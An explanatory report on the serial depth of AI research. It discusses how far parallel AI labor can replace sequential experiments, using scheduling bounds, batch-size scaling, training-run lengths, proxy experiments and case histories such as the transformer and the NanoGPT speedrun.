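# Serial depth of AI research: can parallel AI labor replace sequential experiments?

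## What is the serial depth of research?

The serial depth of a research project is the number of experiments in its longest chain in which each experiment had to wait for the result of the one before. The concept matters most in machine learning, where most progress comes from changing a model, its data or its training method, training the model and measuring whether it improved. Many such experiments are independent and can run in parallel. Others make sense only once an earlier result is in. For example, there is little point in tuning a new training method before knowing whether it works at all.

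AI companies now hand a growing share of this work to AI systems, which makes the length of the chain a practical question. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems match experts at AI research, if running costs are like today's, one leading developer's computing hardware could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. A workforce a thousand times larger would finish about a thousand times sooner if research could be divided up like fruit picking, but if research is a long chain of experiments that each take days, most of the added researchers would spend their time waiting.

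### Latency, throughput, rounds and depth

A baker wants to make a better loaf. Mixing, proofing, baking and tasting take her a day, so her latency, the wall-clock time from starting an experiment to having its result, is one day. Her oven holds eight loaves, so her throughput, the number of experiments completed per unit of time, is eight a day. On Monday she bakes with eight different flours. Those loaves form a round, a set of experiments that all start before anyone knows any of their results. On Tuesday she takes the best flour and tries eight proofing times, and on Wednesday she takes the best proofing time and tries eight oven temperatures. She has baked 24 loaves in three rounds, so the serial depth is three.

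A second oven would double her throughput, but her latency would still be a day. With eight ovens, she could bake all 64 pairings of flour and proofing time on Monday and finish a day early. To finish in one day, she would have to bake all 512 combinations in 64 ovens, and she would learn the same thing that 24 loaves taught her in three days. Running the follow-ups to several possible results before the result is known is called speculative branching.

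*Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that run experiments on Meta's recommendation models, which choose what its users see. One cycle from idea to analyzed result often takes three to seven days, so an agent that took one idea at a time would finish one or two a week. The system therefore runs many ideas at once on separate servers. If twenty are under way and each takes five days, four results arrive per day on average, but each idea still takes five days. When a result suggests a new idea, that idea adds a step to the chain and needs its own three to seven days.

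When there is a deadline, the time each run takes also limits serial depth. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren et al., 2026) gave AI agents eight GPUs (the chips used to train models) and 16 to 24 hours to improve a small language model. If each training run takes four hours, an agent can do at most six in a row in 24 hours, however many it runs in parallel.

Real projects seldom proceed in distinct rounds. *Athanor* (2026), which describes another system for automated research, explains that a researcher who waited for each result before starting the next experiment would leave most of the GPUs idle. Researchers instead start new work whenever hardware is free, using the results they have so far. There is a separate mathematical theory of how much they lose by choosing experiments before earlier results are in.

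Depth counts experiments regardless of how long each one takes, so the chain with the most experiments may not take the most time. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent submitted about 150 training jobs over ten weeks. Excluding the very short runs, the median run took about two and a half hours, while the longest took about six days, or about 57 times as long.

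Other researchers use "serial depth" differently. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, also applies it to the steps inside a single training run, each of which must wait for the one before. Here, those steps count toward the run's latency. In work on monitoring AI models, such as *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), the phrase refers to the longest stretch of computation inside a neural network that never passes through readable text.

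### How long a project must take

Computer scientists worked out the arithmetic of such chains decades ago for programs that run on many processors. Each experiment can be drawn as a dot, with an arrow from one to another if the second had to wait for the first. Let W be the total work, meaning the number of days all the experiments would take one after another, and let D be the number of days the longest chain of arrows takes. Let p be the number of parallel slots, each able to run one experiment at a time.

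Two floors on the total time T follow at once. Even if the work divides perfectly, p slots need W/p days. And no number of slots can finish before the longest chain does, so T is at least D. There is a ceiling as well, provided that the lab never leaves a slot empty while some experiment is ready to start. As Sam Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, sets it out:

max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ W/p + D

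Lecturers at Stony Brook University credit the ceiling to Graham in 1968 and Brent in 1974. The proof splits the days into two kinds. On a day when every slot is busy, the lab gets through p days of work, so there can be at most W/p such days. On a day when some slot is empty, everything that could run is running, including the next experiment in the longest remaining chain. That chain gets a day shorter, so there can be at most D such days. To follow the rule, the lab only needs to know which experiments are ready now, and researchers rarely know much more than that.

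Suppose a project consists of 2,000 experiments of one day each, and its longest chain has 40 of them.

| Parallel slots | W/p (days) | Shortest possible time (days) | Longest time under good scheduling (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 40 | 42 |

With ten slots, the chain has little effect on the project's length. With 100, the project takes between 40 and 60 days, and with 1,000 it still takes at least 40, so the extra 900 slots save at most 20 days. The maximum speedup over a single slot is W/D, which here is 2,000/40, or 50. Cutting each experiment to half a day, by contrast, would halve both W and D, and therefore the bounds in every row of the table.

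Amdahl's law expresses the same ceiling in terms of the share of work that must run in sequence. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions in production computing went to data-management "housekeeping" that seemed to run only in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. On those numbers, extra processors could raise speed at most five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

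The formula now known as Amdahl's law gives the speedup from p processors as 1/(f + (1 − f)/p), where f is the share of the job that must run in sequence. However large p becomes, the speedup stays below 1/f. In the example, f is 40/2,000, or 2%, so the ceiling is again 50. With 100 slots, the speedup is about 34 and the work takes just under 60 days, the slow end of the range in the table. The result is at the slow end because the formula assumes nothing else runs during the sequential part, while a lab can fill its other slots as the chain proceeds.

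Both results assume a job of fixed size, but a lab with 1,000 slots might prefer a bigger one. In 40 days it could run 40,000 one-day experiments. The formulas don't show whether it would learn much from the extra 38,000.

### Three limits that look alike

A lab that adds researchers and sees little gain may have run into any of three limits, and the remedies differ.

A shortage of compute limits throughput because experiments that are ready to start have to wait for hardware. More chips or smaller experiments would shorten the wait. More AI researchers may lengthen it, since they run on chips that could have run experiments.

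When a long chain of experiments is the bottleneck, by contrast, hardware stands idle or runs experiments of little value while everyone waits for a result. More chips don't help, so the only remedies are shorter experiments or fewer links in the chain. Chan and colleagues treat this as a friction separate from compute, and note that training runs can take three months or more. They concede that direct evidence is lacking on how much such processes would slow automated research.

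Research can also be slowed by coordination, the effort of dividing work and putting it back together. Even when the slots are full and results arrive promptly, two teams may have run the same experiment, or nobody may have combined their findings. Trammell, who lists serial depth and coordination as separate bottlenecks, points out that a second copy of a paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing. AI agents also need coordination, because instances that work in parallel often cannot work independently, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*.

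Throughput measurements can hide the other two limits. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents with different specialties shared one record of results and completed 18.15 trials an hour on a model-training task, about 80% of ten times one agent's rate. Ten agents without specialties reached 74%. Both rates are high, but they don't measure how many trials repeated one another or had to wait for earlier trials to finish.

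Adding compute is a partial test of whether sequential steps limit research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran one AI agent's projects on eight more powerful GPUs with a matched budget. The average score of the results fell by 0.24, and the study concludes that compute was not the binding constraint. The limit could have been the sequential steps, but it could equally have been the quality of the agent's ideas.

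Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies Amdahl's law to the company itself. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and human review of that code has become a new bottleneck. The essay attributes most large-scale research progress to how fast experiments run, how many run at once and how soon results arrive. These factors describe latency and throughput, and the essay does not treat serial depth as a separate factor.

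### More researchers or faster ones

"More AI labor" can mean more copies of an AI researcher or faster copies. Neither adds chips, but they relieve different limits. Extra copies raise throughput where labor is scarcer than chips, because more ideas can be coded and launched, and more results read, at the same time. They also make coordination harder and don't shorten the time a chain of sequential experiments takes. Faster copies do shorten it, but only by reducing the time spent thinking between one result and the next experiment. They also need less coordination, because one fast researcher can do work that several slow ones would have to divide.

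Suppose each one-day run in the 40-link chain also requires two days of reading the last result and preparing the next experiment. The chain then takes 120 days. Ten times as many researchers would still need 120 days if they cannot divide that work. Researchers who think ten times faster would need 48 days, and those who think a hundred times faster would need a little under 41. Thinking even faster would save less than one more day, because the runs alone take 40.

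The share of a real link spent on thinking varies a good deal. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, experiments took 67–83% of the time of the three AI agents, whose runs averaged 4 to 13 hours. If every other stage had taken no time, the agents would have been only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. The gain from faster thinking could be larger, because the experiment stage may include some of the agents' coding and debugging.

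When experiments are very short, language-model output can take up most of the time. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an AI agent improved a program that directs other AI models in simulated social dilemmas. The agent's own reading, planning and editing took 25.6 of 62.2 hours, or 41%. Most of the remaining time was also language-model output, and the simulations took roughly 2–8% of the total. A faster model would speed up nearly all of this work. During a three-month training run, by contrast, thinking speed matters little.

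### Two answers

Trammell argues that parallel labor cannot fully replace sequential experiments. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. They must find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over, and no number of engineers could do that in ten minutes. More compute lets a lab run more streams of experiments at once, but in his account only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each stream. He thinks better tools can also raise the limit on useful parallel work. For instance, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test changes in parallel.

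*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* gives the opposing answer, that a capable enough researcher can get around most of the sequence. The page is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI. It acknowledges that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, since they would sometimes have to wait for results. But it argues that thought can replace experiments. Old data may already contain the answer, or many quick, unreliable tests run in parallel may replace a slow, reliable one. A researcher can also prepare for each of the ten most likely outcomes and skip the test. The page gives the example of the early GPS satellites, which carried one clock setting that followed Einstein's theory and one that did not, so the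 launch did not have to wait until someone settled which was right.

In terms of the bound, Trammell treats D as depending mostly on the tools that exist at the time. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a good enough researcher can keep shortening D with extra experiments and better thinking.

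## How short can a single machine learning experiment be?

How long a chain of experiments takes depends on the number of experiments and the length of each one. In machine learning, the slow part of an experiment is usually the training run, in which computers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, to improve its performance. Labs can shorten a run by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point. Beyond that, they need faster chips or a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

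### Why more chips stop helping

Training consists of many small updates to a model's weights. For each update, the chips measure the model's error on a batch of examples and compute the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would reduce that error fastest. They then move the weights in that direction and repeat with a new batch. Each gradient depends on the weights from the previous update, so no lab can compute the thousandth update before the 999th.

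But the examples within a batch don't depend on one another, so a hundred chips can each process a hundredth of the batch and then average their gradients. A larger batch also gives a more accurate gradient, just as a larger poll gives a more accurate average, so each update can change the weights more and the run needs fewer updates. Once the gradient is almost exact, though, doubling the batch again doubles the computation per update and produces nearly the same update.

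McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. In their model, the most progress one update can make is a fixed maximum divided by 1 + B*/B. Here B is the batch size and B*, the critical batch size, is roughly the size at which the random error in the gradient is as large as the gradient itself. The number of updates S that a run needs to reach a given performance is then

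S = S_min (1 + B*/B)

where S_min is the number it would need with an unlimited batch. The run processes B × S examples, which comes to E_min (1 + B/B*), where E_min is the smallest number of examples that would do at any batch size.

Suppose a run needs at least 500,000 updates, and the lab adds chips in proportion to the batch size so that each update always takes five seconds.

| Batch size | Updates | Examples processed | Length of the run |
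|---|---|---|---|
| B*/10 | 11 S_min | 1.1 E_min | 318 days |
| B* | 2 S_min | 2 E_min | 58 days |
| 10B* | 1.1 S_min | 11 E_min | 32 days |
| 100B* | 1.01 S_min | 101 E_min | 29 days |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size takes ten times as many chips and makes the run 5.5 times as fast. Raising it another hundredfold takes a hundred times as many chips and about fifty times as much computation, but cuts the time by slightly less than half.

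The critical batch size varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found values ranging from 20 images, for a small model that compresses pictures of house numbers, to an estimated 10 million observations or more, for agents that play the video game Dota 2 in teams of five. They suspect that the variety of situations in the game makes its gradients noisier. The critical size also typically grows tenfold or more during a run, so extra chips help least at the start.

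In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), Shallue, Lee and colleagues tested how batch size affects the number of updates needed in training, without assuming a formula. They trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of model, dataset and training algorithm, and tuned the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) separately for every batch size. In every combination, doubling the batch at first halved the number of updates, then helped less and less, and finally did nothing. The batch size at which the gains ended depended on the model and the algorithm. Training with momentum, which adds part of the previous updates to the next one, could use much larger batches than training without it.

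In 2017, Goyal and colleagues cut the training time of an image classifier from 29 hours on 8 GPUs to one hour on 256 (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*). They increased the batch size 32-fold, from 256 images to 8,192, and accuracy stayed the same.

### Language models and reinforcement learning

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size, the largest batch that does not slow learning, for two recent language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The researchers launched short runs at different batch sizes from copies of each model saved at various stages of training. The critical size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens (the word fragments that language models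 read and write). It was similar for both models.

Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model with a batch that grew over the run from 1,024 documents to 4,096. It needed 43% fewer updates than a run with a constant batch of 1,024 and reached a slightly lower training error, though it did slightly worse on downstream tasks. They also found that McCandlish's method of predicting the critical batch size from the noise in the gradient gave answers several orders of magnitude too low. This casts doubt on the prediction method more than on the curve itself, since Shallue's team found the same general shape by direct measurement.

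The critical batch size also rises with the amount of data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from earlier measurements by Zhang and colleagues, in which it grows as the 0.47 power of the total number of training tokens. Under this rule, ten times the data would allow a batch about three times as large, so a run at the critical size would need about 3.4 times as many updates. Larger runs would therefore need more sequential updates even with as many chips as they can use.

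Better algorithms can move the limit. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and most language models have long used some version of Adam. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) finds that a newer optimizer, Muon, has a critical batch size at least as large as that of AdamW, a version of Adam, and that Muon's advantage widens as batches grow. Its language model tests used a small model, with 320 million weights. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) argues that the usual way to compare optimizers' critical batch sizes, finding the bend in a plot of updates against batch size, is a poor guide.

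In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Li and colleagues trained a language model this way on math problems, always on the same hardware, until it scored 77% on competition questions. With 1,024 attempts per update, training took 120 updates and 11.9 hours. With 8,192 attempts per update, it took 15 updates but still 8.4 hours, because the same chips had to do eight times as much work per update.

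Batches larger than that needed 60% more answers in total to reach the same score. With batches of 32,768 answers, the run took only six updates but 14 hours. The internal chain was still getting shorter, so a lab with more chips might have finished sooner. These counts are coarse because the team could compare scores only at points where it had tested the model.

### The time each update takes

These results concern the number of updates, but each update also takes a minimum amount of time, because the chips must combine their gradients before the next one can begin. Suppose an update takes four seconds of computation and one second of communication. Spreading the same batch over four times as many chips cuts the computation to one second but leaves the communication at one second or more. The update then takes at least two seconds instead of five, a speedup of at most 2.5 times. Even with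 unlimited chips, it would take at least one second without a faster network.

Shallue and colleagues ignored this cost to isolate the effect of batch size. They considered that realistic for the tightly connected clusters of Google's own chips, where the time per update stayed almost constant over a range of batch sizes. A lab can also split the model itself across chips, but how far it can be split depends on its size and structure, and the pieces have to exchange data within every update.

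Reinforcement learning on language models adds another sequential step. Li and colleagues point out that a model must finish each token of its answer before it can compute the next. At 50 tokens a second, an answer of 16,000 tokens takes more than five minutes, however many other answers the cluster is writing at the same time. Li and colleagues' system reduces the wait by collecting answers continuously during training.

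### How long frontier runs take

According to a table kept by the research institute Epoch AI, training took 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020, 64 days for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 95 days for GPT-4 in 2023. Since then, the largest runs have stayed at around three months, with 89 days for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B in 2024 and 90 days for xAI's Grok 3 in early 2025. Some smaller models took longer, such as LG's EXAONE 4.0 at 133 days. The table ends in July 2025, so it does not cover the past year's frontier models.

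AI companies have used their extra hardware for larger training runs rather than shorter ones. Epoch AI estimates, from 38 models, that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold per year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). But Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so the increase in computation between those two models came entirely from more and better chips.

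Labs have an economic reason not to make runs much longer. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* starts from the fact that a lab can buy better chips if it waits before starting. If the value of a day's computation grows at a continuous rate g per year, then a run of L years that must end on a fixed date delivers a total value proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g.

Epoch AI now estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chip price-performance by a factor of 1.35. Together these give g ≈ 1.4 and a longest sensible run of about 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6 to 14 months. At the current pace of growth, frontier runs would reach that length around 2027. In a comment on the forum post *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*, Epoch says the argument gives an upper bound and that other considerations also affect how long labs train.

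The same formula implies that faster research would shorten the runs worth doing. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as they do now, L would fall to about a month.

There is less data on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's table lists training times of 44 days for AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the game StarCraft II, and 296 days for OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent. It has no separate figures for the reinforcement learning that language models now go through after pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text.

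### How researchers avoid full-length runs

A three-month experiment is slow and also takes up hardware that could run many others. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that a run of 10^27 operations, about 50 times the size of GPT-4's, would need at least 200,000 GPUs at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000. On those figures, OpenAI could have run at most two at once. Labs therefore test most ideas in proxy experiments, smaller or shorter runs that stand in for the full-scale one.

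The simplest proxy is a smaller model. A lab can also train a series of small models of increasing size and fit a curve, known as a scaling law, that predicts the performance of a model it has not trained. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes pretraining as having settled on recipes whose results scale predictably with computation. The batch size rule from Zhang and colleagues works the same way. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* applies this rule instead of testing batch sizes on every model, then reduces the result by 20% for safety and rounds down to a power of two.

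The best value of a setting such as the learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. A method called muP (maximal update parametrization) addresses this by rescaling the initial weights and the learning rates of different layers according to the model's width. The best learning rate then stays roughly the same as the model gets wider, so researchers can tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one.

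Researchers can also shorten a run instead of shrinking the model, for example by stopping early when a run looks unpromising. Merrill and colleagues tested batch sizes with runs of 2 billion tokens each, about a third of a percent of a 600-billion-token budget. Their method relies on the assumption that a run that has caught up by the end of the short test will not fall behind later.

Proxy experiments can save a lot of calendar time. Suppose a lab makes ten decisions in sequence, and each would take a 90-day run to settle. If a three-day proxy can settle each one, then ten proxies and one full-scale run to confirm the result take 120 days instead of 900. However, if the full-scale run shows that the first decision was wrong, the lab may have to repeat most of the chain.

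### When small runs mislead

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of small proxy experiments giving misleading results. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* finds that different training methods level off at different levels of performance, and that a method that looks better with little compute can be worse with a lot. It adds that without a reliable way to identify promising methods in advance, progress depends on large experiments that most academic researchers cannot afford.

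A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose method A has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours, while method B has a ceiling of 70% but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. Suppose also that both score ceiling × C/(C + halfway point), where C is the compute spent in GPU-hours. A then leads by 30% to 14% at 1,000 GPU-hours, the two are level at 17,000, and B leads by 67% to 59% at a full scale of 100,000. A lab that tested both methods at a tenth of full scale would choose A, the worse method at full scale. A lab that ran each at several budgets and estimated both ceilings might choose correctly, but it would need runs long enough to show the curves bending.

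Short pretraining runs can mislead too, particularly about batch size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that larger batches typically do worse than smaller ones at first but overtake them with enough training tokens. A test that stopped early would favor the smaller batch.

The evidence is mixed on whether batch size results carry over between model sizes. Merrill and colleagues found similar critical batch sizes in their two models, which fits earlier work. But Shallue and colleagues found that narrower versions of a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, kept benefiting up to larger batch sizes than wider ones did. They trained their Transformers on much less text, and the effect may not apply to modern pretraining. If it does apply, a batch size chosen using a small model would be too large for the full-size one.

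A proxy can also fail because its comparison would be unfair at any scale. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 answers and raised the learning rate to match, the run time fell from 11.9 hours to 9.5. When they doubled the batch without raising the learning rate, the run took 16.9 hours. Someone who had tried only the second version would have concluded that larger batches don't help. Shallue's team argues that differences in tuning and compute budgets explain many of the published disagreements about batch size. Fair comparisons therefore need more runs, but most of them can be done in parallel.

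Decisions most need a test at scale when the ranking of the options can change with scale, as it can for the choice of reinforcement learning method or of optimizer and batch schedule for a very long run. Engineering also needs tests at scale, because a test on eight chips reveals little about whether 100,000 will work together for three months. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work, which included watching training runs for cluster faults and investigating network and hardware problems. Two of them stressed the importance of organizing training across many chips, which Owen describes as vital at large compute budgets and poorly documented.

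### From minutes to months

The table shows how many runs of various lengths fit back to back into a year. The times come from Epoch AI, except those for the image classifier and the math-trained language model, which come from Li and colleagues.

| Training run | Length | Most runs in a row per year |
|---|---|---|
| Swift, a drone-racing system (2023) | about 43 minutes | about 12,000 |
| Image classifier on 256 GPUs (2017) | 1 hour | 8,760 |
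| Reinforcement learning on math problems (2026) | 8.4 hours | about 1,040 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 15 days | 24 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95 days | 3 |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | 296 days | 1 |

Some AI agents work with even shorter runs, of about five minutes, but those can only train very small models.

More chips would let a lab run more of these experiments at once, and would shorten the ones whose batches are still well below the critical size. Faster chips would shorten all of them. In the earlier example, the run at the critical batch size took 58 days. Chips twice as fast, and a network twice as fast, would cut it to 29 days for the same amount of computation. A hundred times as many of the original chips would also cut it to about 29 days, but would use fifty times the computation.

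Shallue and colleagues similarly suggested that if extra parallelism brings little benefit, hardware designers might aim for the fastest possible sequential execution instead. The kind of speed that matters depends on the experiment. According to Li and colleagues, when a model generates only a few answers at once, chips are often limited by how fast they can read the model's weights from memory. In that case, faster memory would help, but doubling a chip's arithmetic speed would make little difference.

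## How much did each machine learning advance need earlier ones?

The number of experiments that must run in sequence is harder to measure than the time each one takes, because researchers rarely record which experiments they could have run sooner. The history of machine learning gives a rough guide. Its main advances came one after another over decades, and nearly all built on earlier work. But if many of them could have come sooner or in a different order, the necessary sequence is much shorter than the historical one.

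### Three kinds of dependence

An advance may use an earlier one as a component. For example, a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, is made by further training a pretrained language model, so the pretrained model must come first.

An earlier result may also have given researchers a good reason to run an experiment that was already possible. For example, OpenAI showed in September 2024 that long written reasoning greatly improved a model's math scores, which gave other companies a reason to spend heavily on the same idea.

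Finally, an advance may have had to wait for hardware, because a useful test would have cost too much on older chips.

Extra researchers can most easily make up for a missing hint, since with enough compute they can try ideas that nobody yet has reason to believe in. A missing part is harder to work around, because several teams can try to build it at once but the follow-up work has to wait or use a crude substitute. If the hardware is missing, researchers can only look for a proxy experiment that runs on the chips they have.

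### The road to the transformer

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer in June 2017. It combined three earlier inventions: attention, residual connections and layer normalization.

Attention came from machine translation. In 2014, several teams were building translators out of two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The first network condensed the sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length, and the second wrote a translation from that list. Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues found that quality fell as sentences got longer. That September, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio guessed that the fixed-length list was the cause. They gave the second network access to every word of the original and had it assign each one a weight, which they called attention. So attention built on the two-network translator, and the finding about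 long sentences helped identify the problem it addressed.

Residual connections came from image recognition. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft noticed that a plain 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the images it had trained on. In December 2015, they added connections that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, which let them train networks with 152 layers. The error finding mostly showed them where to look. Their networks also used batch normalization, a method from earlier that year that keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale.

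Batch normalization adjusts each signal using its average over a batch of examples, which is awkward to do in recurrent networks. In July 2016, Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton published layer normalization, which uses averages within a single example instead. They took the main idea from batch normalization and learned what to change from its difficulty with recurrent networks.

Vaswani's team kept attention and dropped the recurrent networks, because reading words one at a time prevented the chips from working in parallel. They had a hint that this might work from Ankur Parikh and colleagues, who in 2016 had used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and matched the best systems of the time. Hardware mattered less, since the standard transformer trained for only 12 hours on eight GPUs, and the large version for three and a half days.

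The longest chain here has four advances in under three years: the two-network translator, attention, attention without recurrence, and the transformer. Residual connections and normalization formed a separate branch, which could have come before or after attention. Four training runs of three and a half days each take two weeks, so training the successful models accounts for little of the time between these advances. The publications don't show how many failed experiments came in between, or how many of those had to run in order.

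Later work tested whether the transformer needed all its parts. In 2021, Yihe Dong and colleagues proved that in a deep stack of only attention layers, the outputs for different words quickly become nearly identical, and that residual connections prevent this. In 2023, Bobby He and colleagues trained deep transformers without residual connections or normalization by changing how they initialized attention. These transformers needed about five times as many updates to match standard ones. With residual connections but no normalization, their transformers trained as fast as standard ones.

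A lab without residual connections could therefore have built a working transformer, at perhaps five times the cost. But it would have needed the 2023 method, which drew on years of theory about how signals travel through deep networks, so this route may not have been shorter.

### The road to reasoning models

The second chain leads from pretrained language models to models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

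| Advance | Date | What it relied on | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, a transformer pretrained on text | June 2018 | The transformer, and evidence that pretraining on text helps | Part, where to look |
| GPT-3, with 175 billion weights | May 2020 | Measurements showing steady gains from size, and a very large cluster | Where to look, hardware |
| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | Early 2022 | GPT-3, and a 2017 method for learning from human preferences | Part |
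| Chain-of-thought prompting, which elicits step-by-step answers | January 2022 | Very large pretrained models | Part, hardware |
| OpenAI's o1, trained to reason by reinforcement learning | September 2024 | A pretrained model, and evidence that written steps help | Part, where to look |
| DeepSeek-R1, similar but with published methods | January 2025 | A pretrained model, and o1's results | Part, where to look |

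Hardware matters more in this chain of advances than in the one that led to the transformer. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. Jason Wei and colleagues, who introduced chain-of-thought prompting, found that it helped only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more.

Some of these advances depended on earlier ones less than their order suggests. InstructGPT followed GPT-3, but people who compared their answers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and OpenAI trained a smaller version of it on human preferences that year. So as far as hardware was concerned, instruction tuning could have come before GPT-3. But GPT-3 did bring OpenAI customers, whose requests it used as training data for InstructGPT.

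How large a model had to be for instruction tuning to help also depended on the training method. In 2021, a Google team reported that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. A year later, another Google team trained on far more tasks and improved models with as few as 80 million weights. A researcher in 2021 might reasonably have concluded that instruction tuning had to wait for bigger computers, when a better training set would have been enough.

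DeepSeek came close to testing whether reasoning training could have come before instruction tuning. Before making R1, it took a pretrained model without instruction tuning and trained it by reinforcement learning, using automatic checks of the answers as the reward. This model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71% on a competition math test. Reasoning training therefore did not need instruction tuning first, even though instruction tuning was developed earlier.

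However, the pretrained model was trained on web text from after ChatGPT's release, which included answers written by instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek acknowledged that the model may have learned from those answers indirectly. The same experiment might have failed on GPT-3 in 2020.

Cheap copies of the result have the same problem. In January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley spent under $30 using reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion weights to solve a number puzzle by trying and checking answers. The model came from a family pretrained on up to 18 trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning would have been affordable years earlier, but the small pretrained model did not yet exist.

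### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most of machine learning's history is recorded only in papers, which leave out the order in which people tried things. The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model with 124 million weights as fast as possible, comes closer to a dated record. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants get eight H100 GPUs and must reach a loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) of 3.28 or lower. They may change almost anything except the text itself. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target.

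| Record | Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point, based on Andrej Karpathy's code |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimizer |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several newer architecture features |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | A faster form of attention over longer stretches of text |
| 20 | January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Six or so changes to attention and optimizers |
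| 77 | March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Small gains across the system |

The first 20 records made training 15 times as fast in under eight months. The next 57 roughly doubled the speed over 14 months. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described a submission that lowered the record from about 81.8 seconds to 81.2, about 33 times as fast as the starting point.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records up to March 2026. Techniques that contestants imported from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7-times speedup, adaptations of existing ideas for a 3.0-times speedup, and new inventions for a 1.6-times speedup. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31 times. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions.

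Changes that METR rated as shallow or moderate, such as upgrading software or tuning settings, account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold improvement, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deep ideas. Early records came mostly from changes to the model's architecture, middle ones from changes to its attention and to how work is divided between chips, and recent ones increasingly from changes to the optimizer and low-level code.

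Imported techniques depended little on the contest's earlier records, since they already existed elsewhere. Contestants could have applied many of them all at once in May 2024. Exceptions include the attention library used for record 12, which had just been released.

Other records clearly needed earlier ones. Judging from Jordan's descriptions, at least eight of the 20 records after the first refine something that an earlier record introduced. The clearest example is a chain of four records in 13 days involving value embeddings, which are extra word-specific information that the model feeds into its attention layers. One contestant added them on December 4, 2024, and others connected them across layers on December 8, split them on December 10 and made them sparser on December 17.

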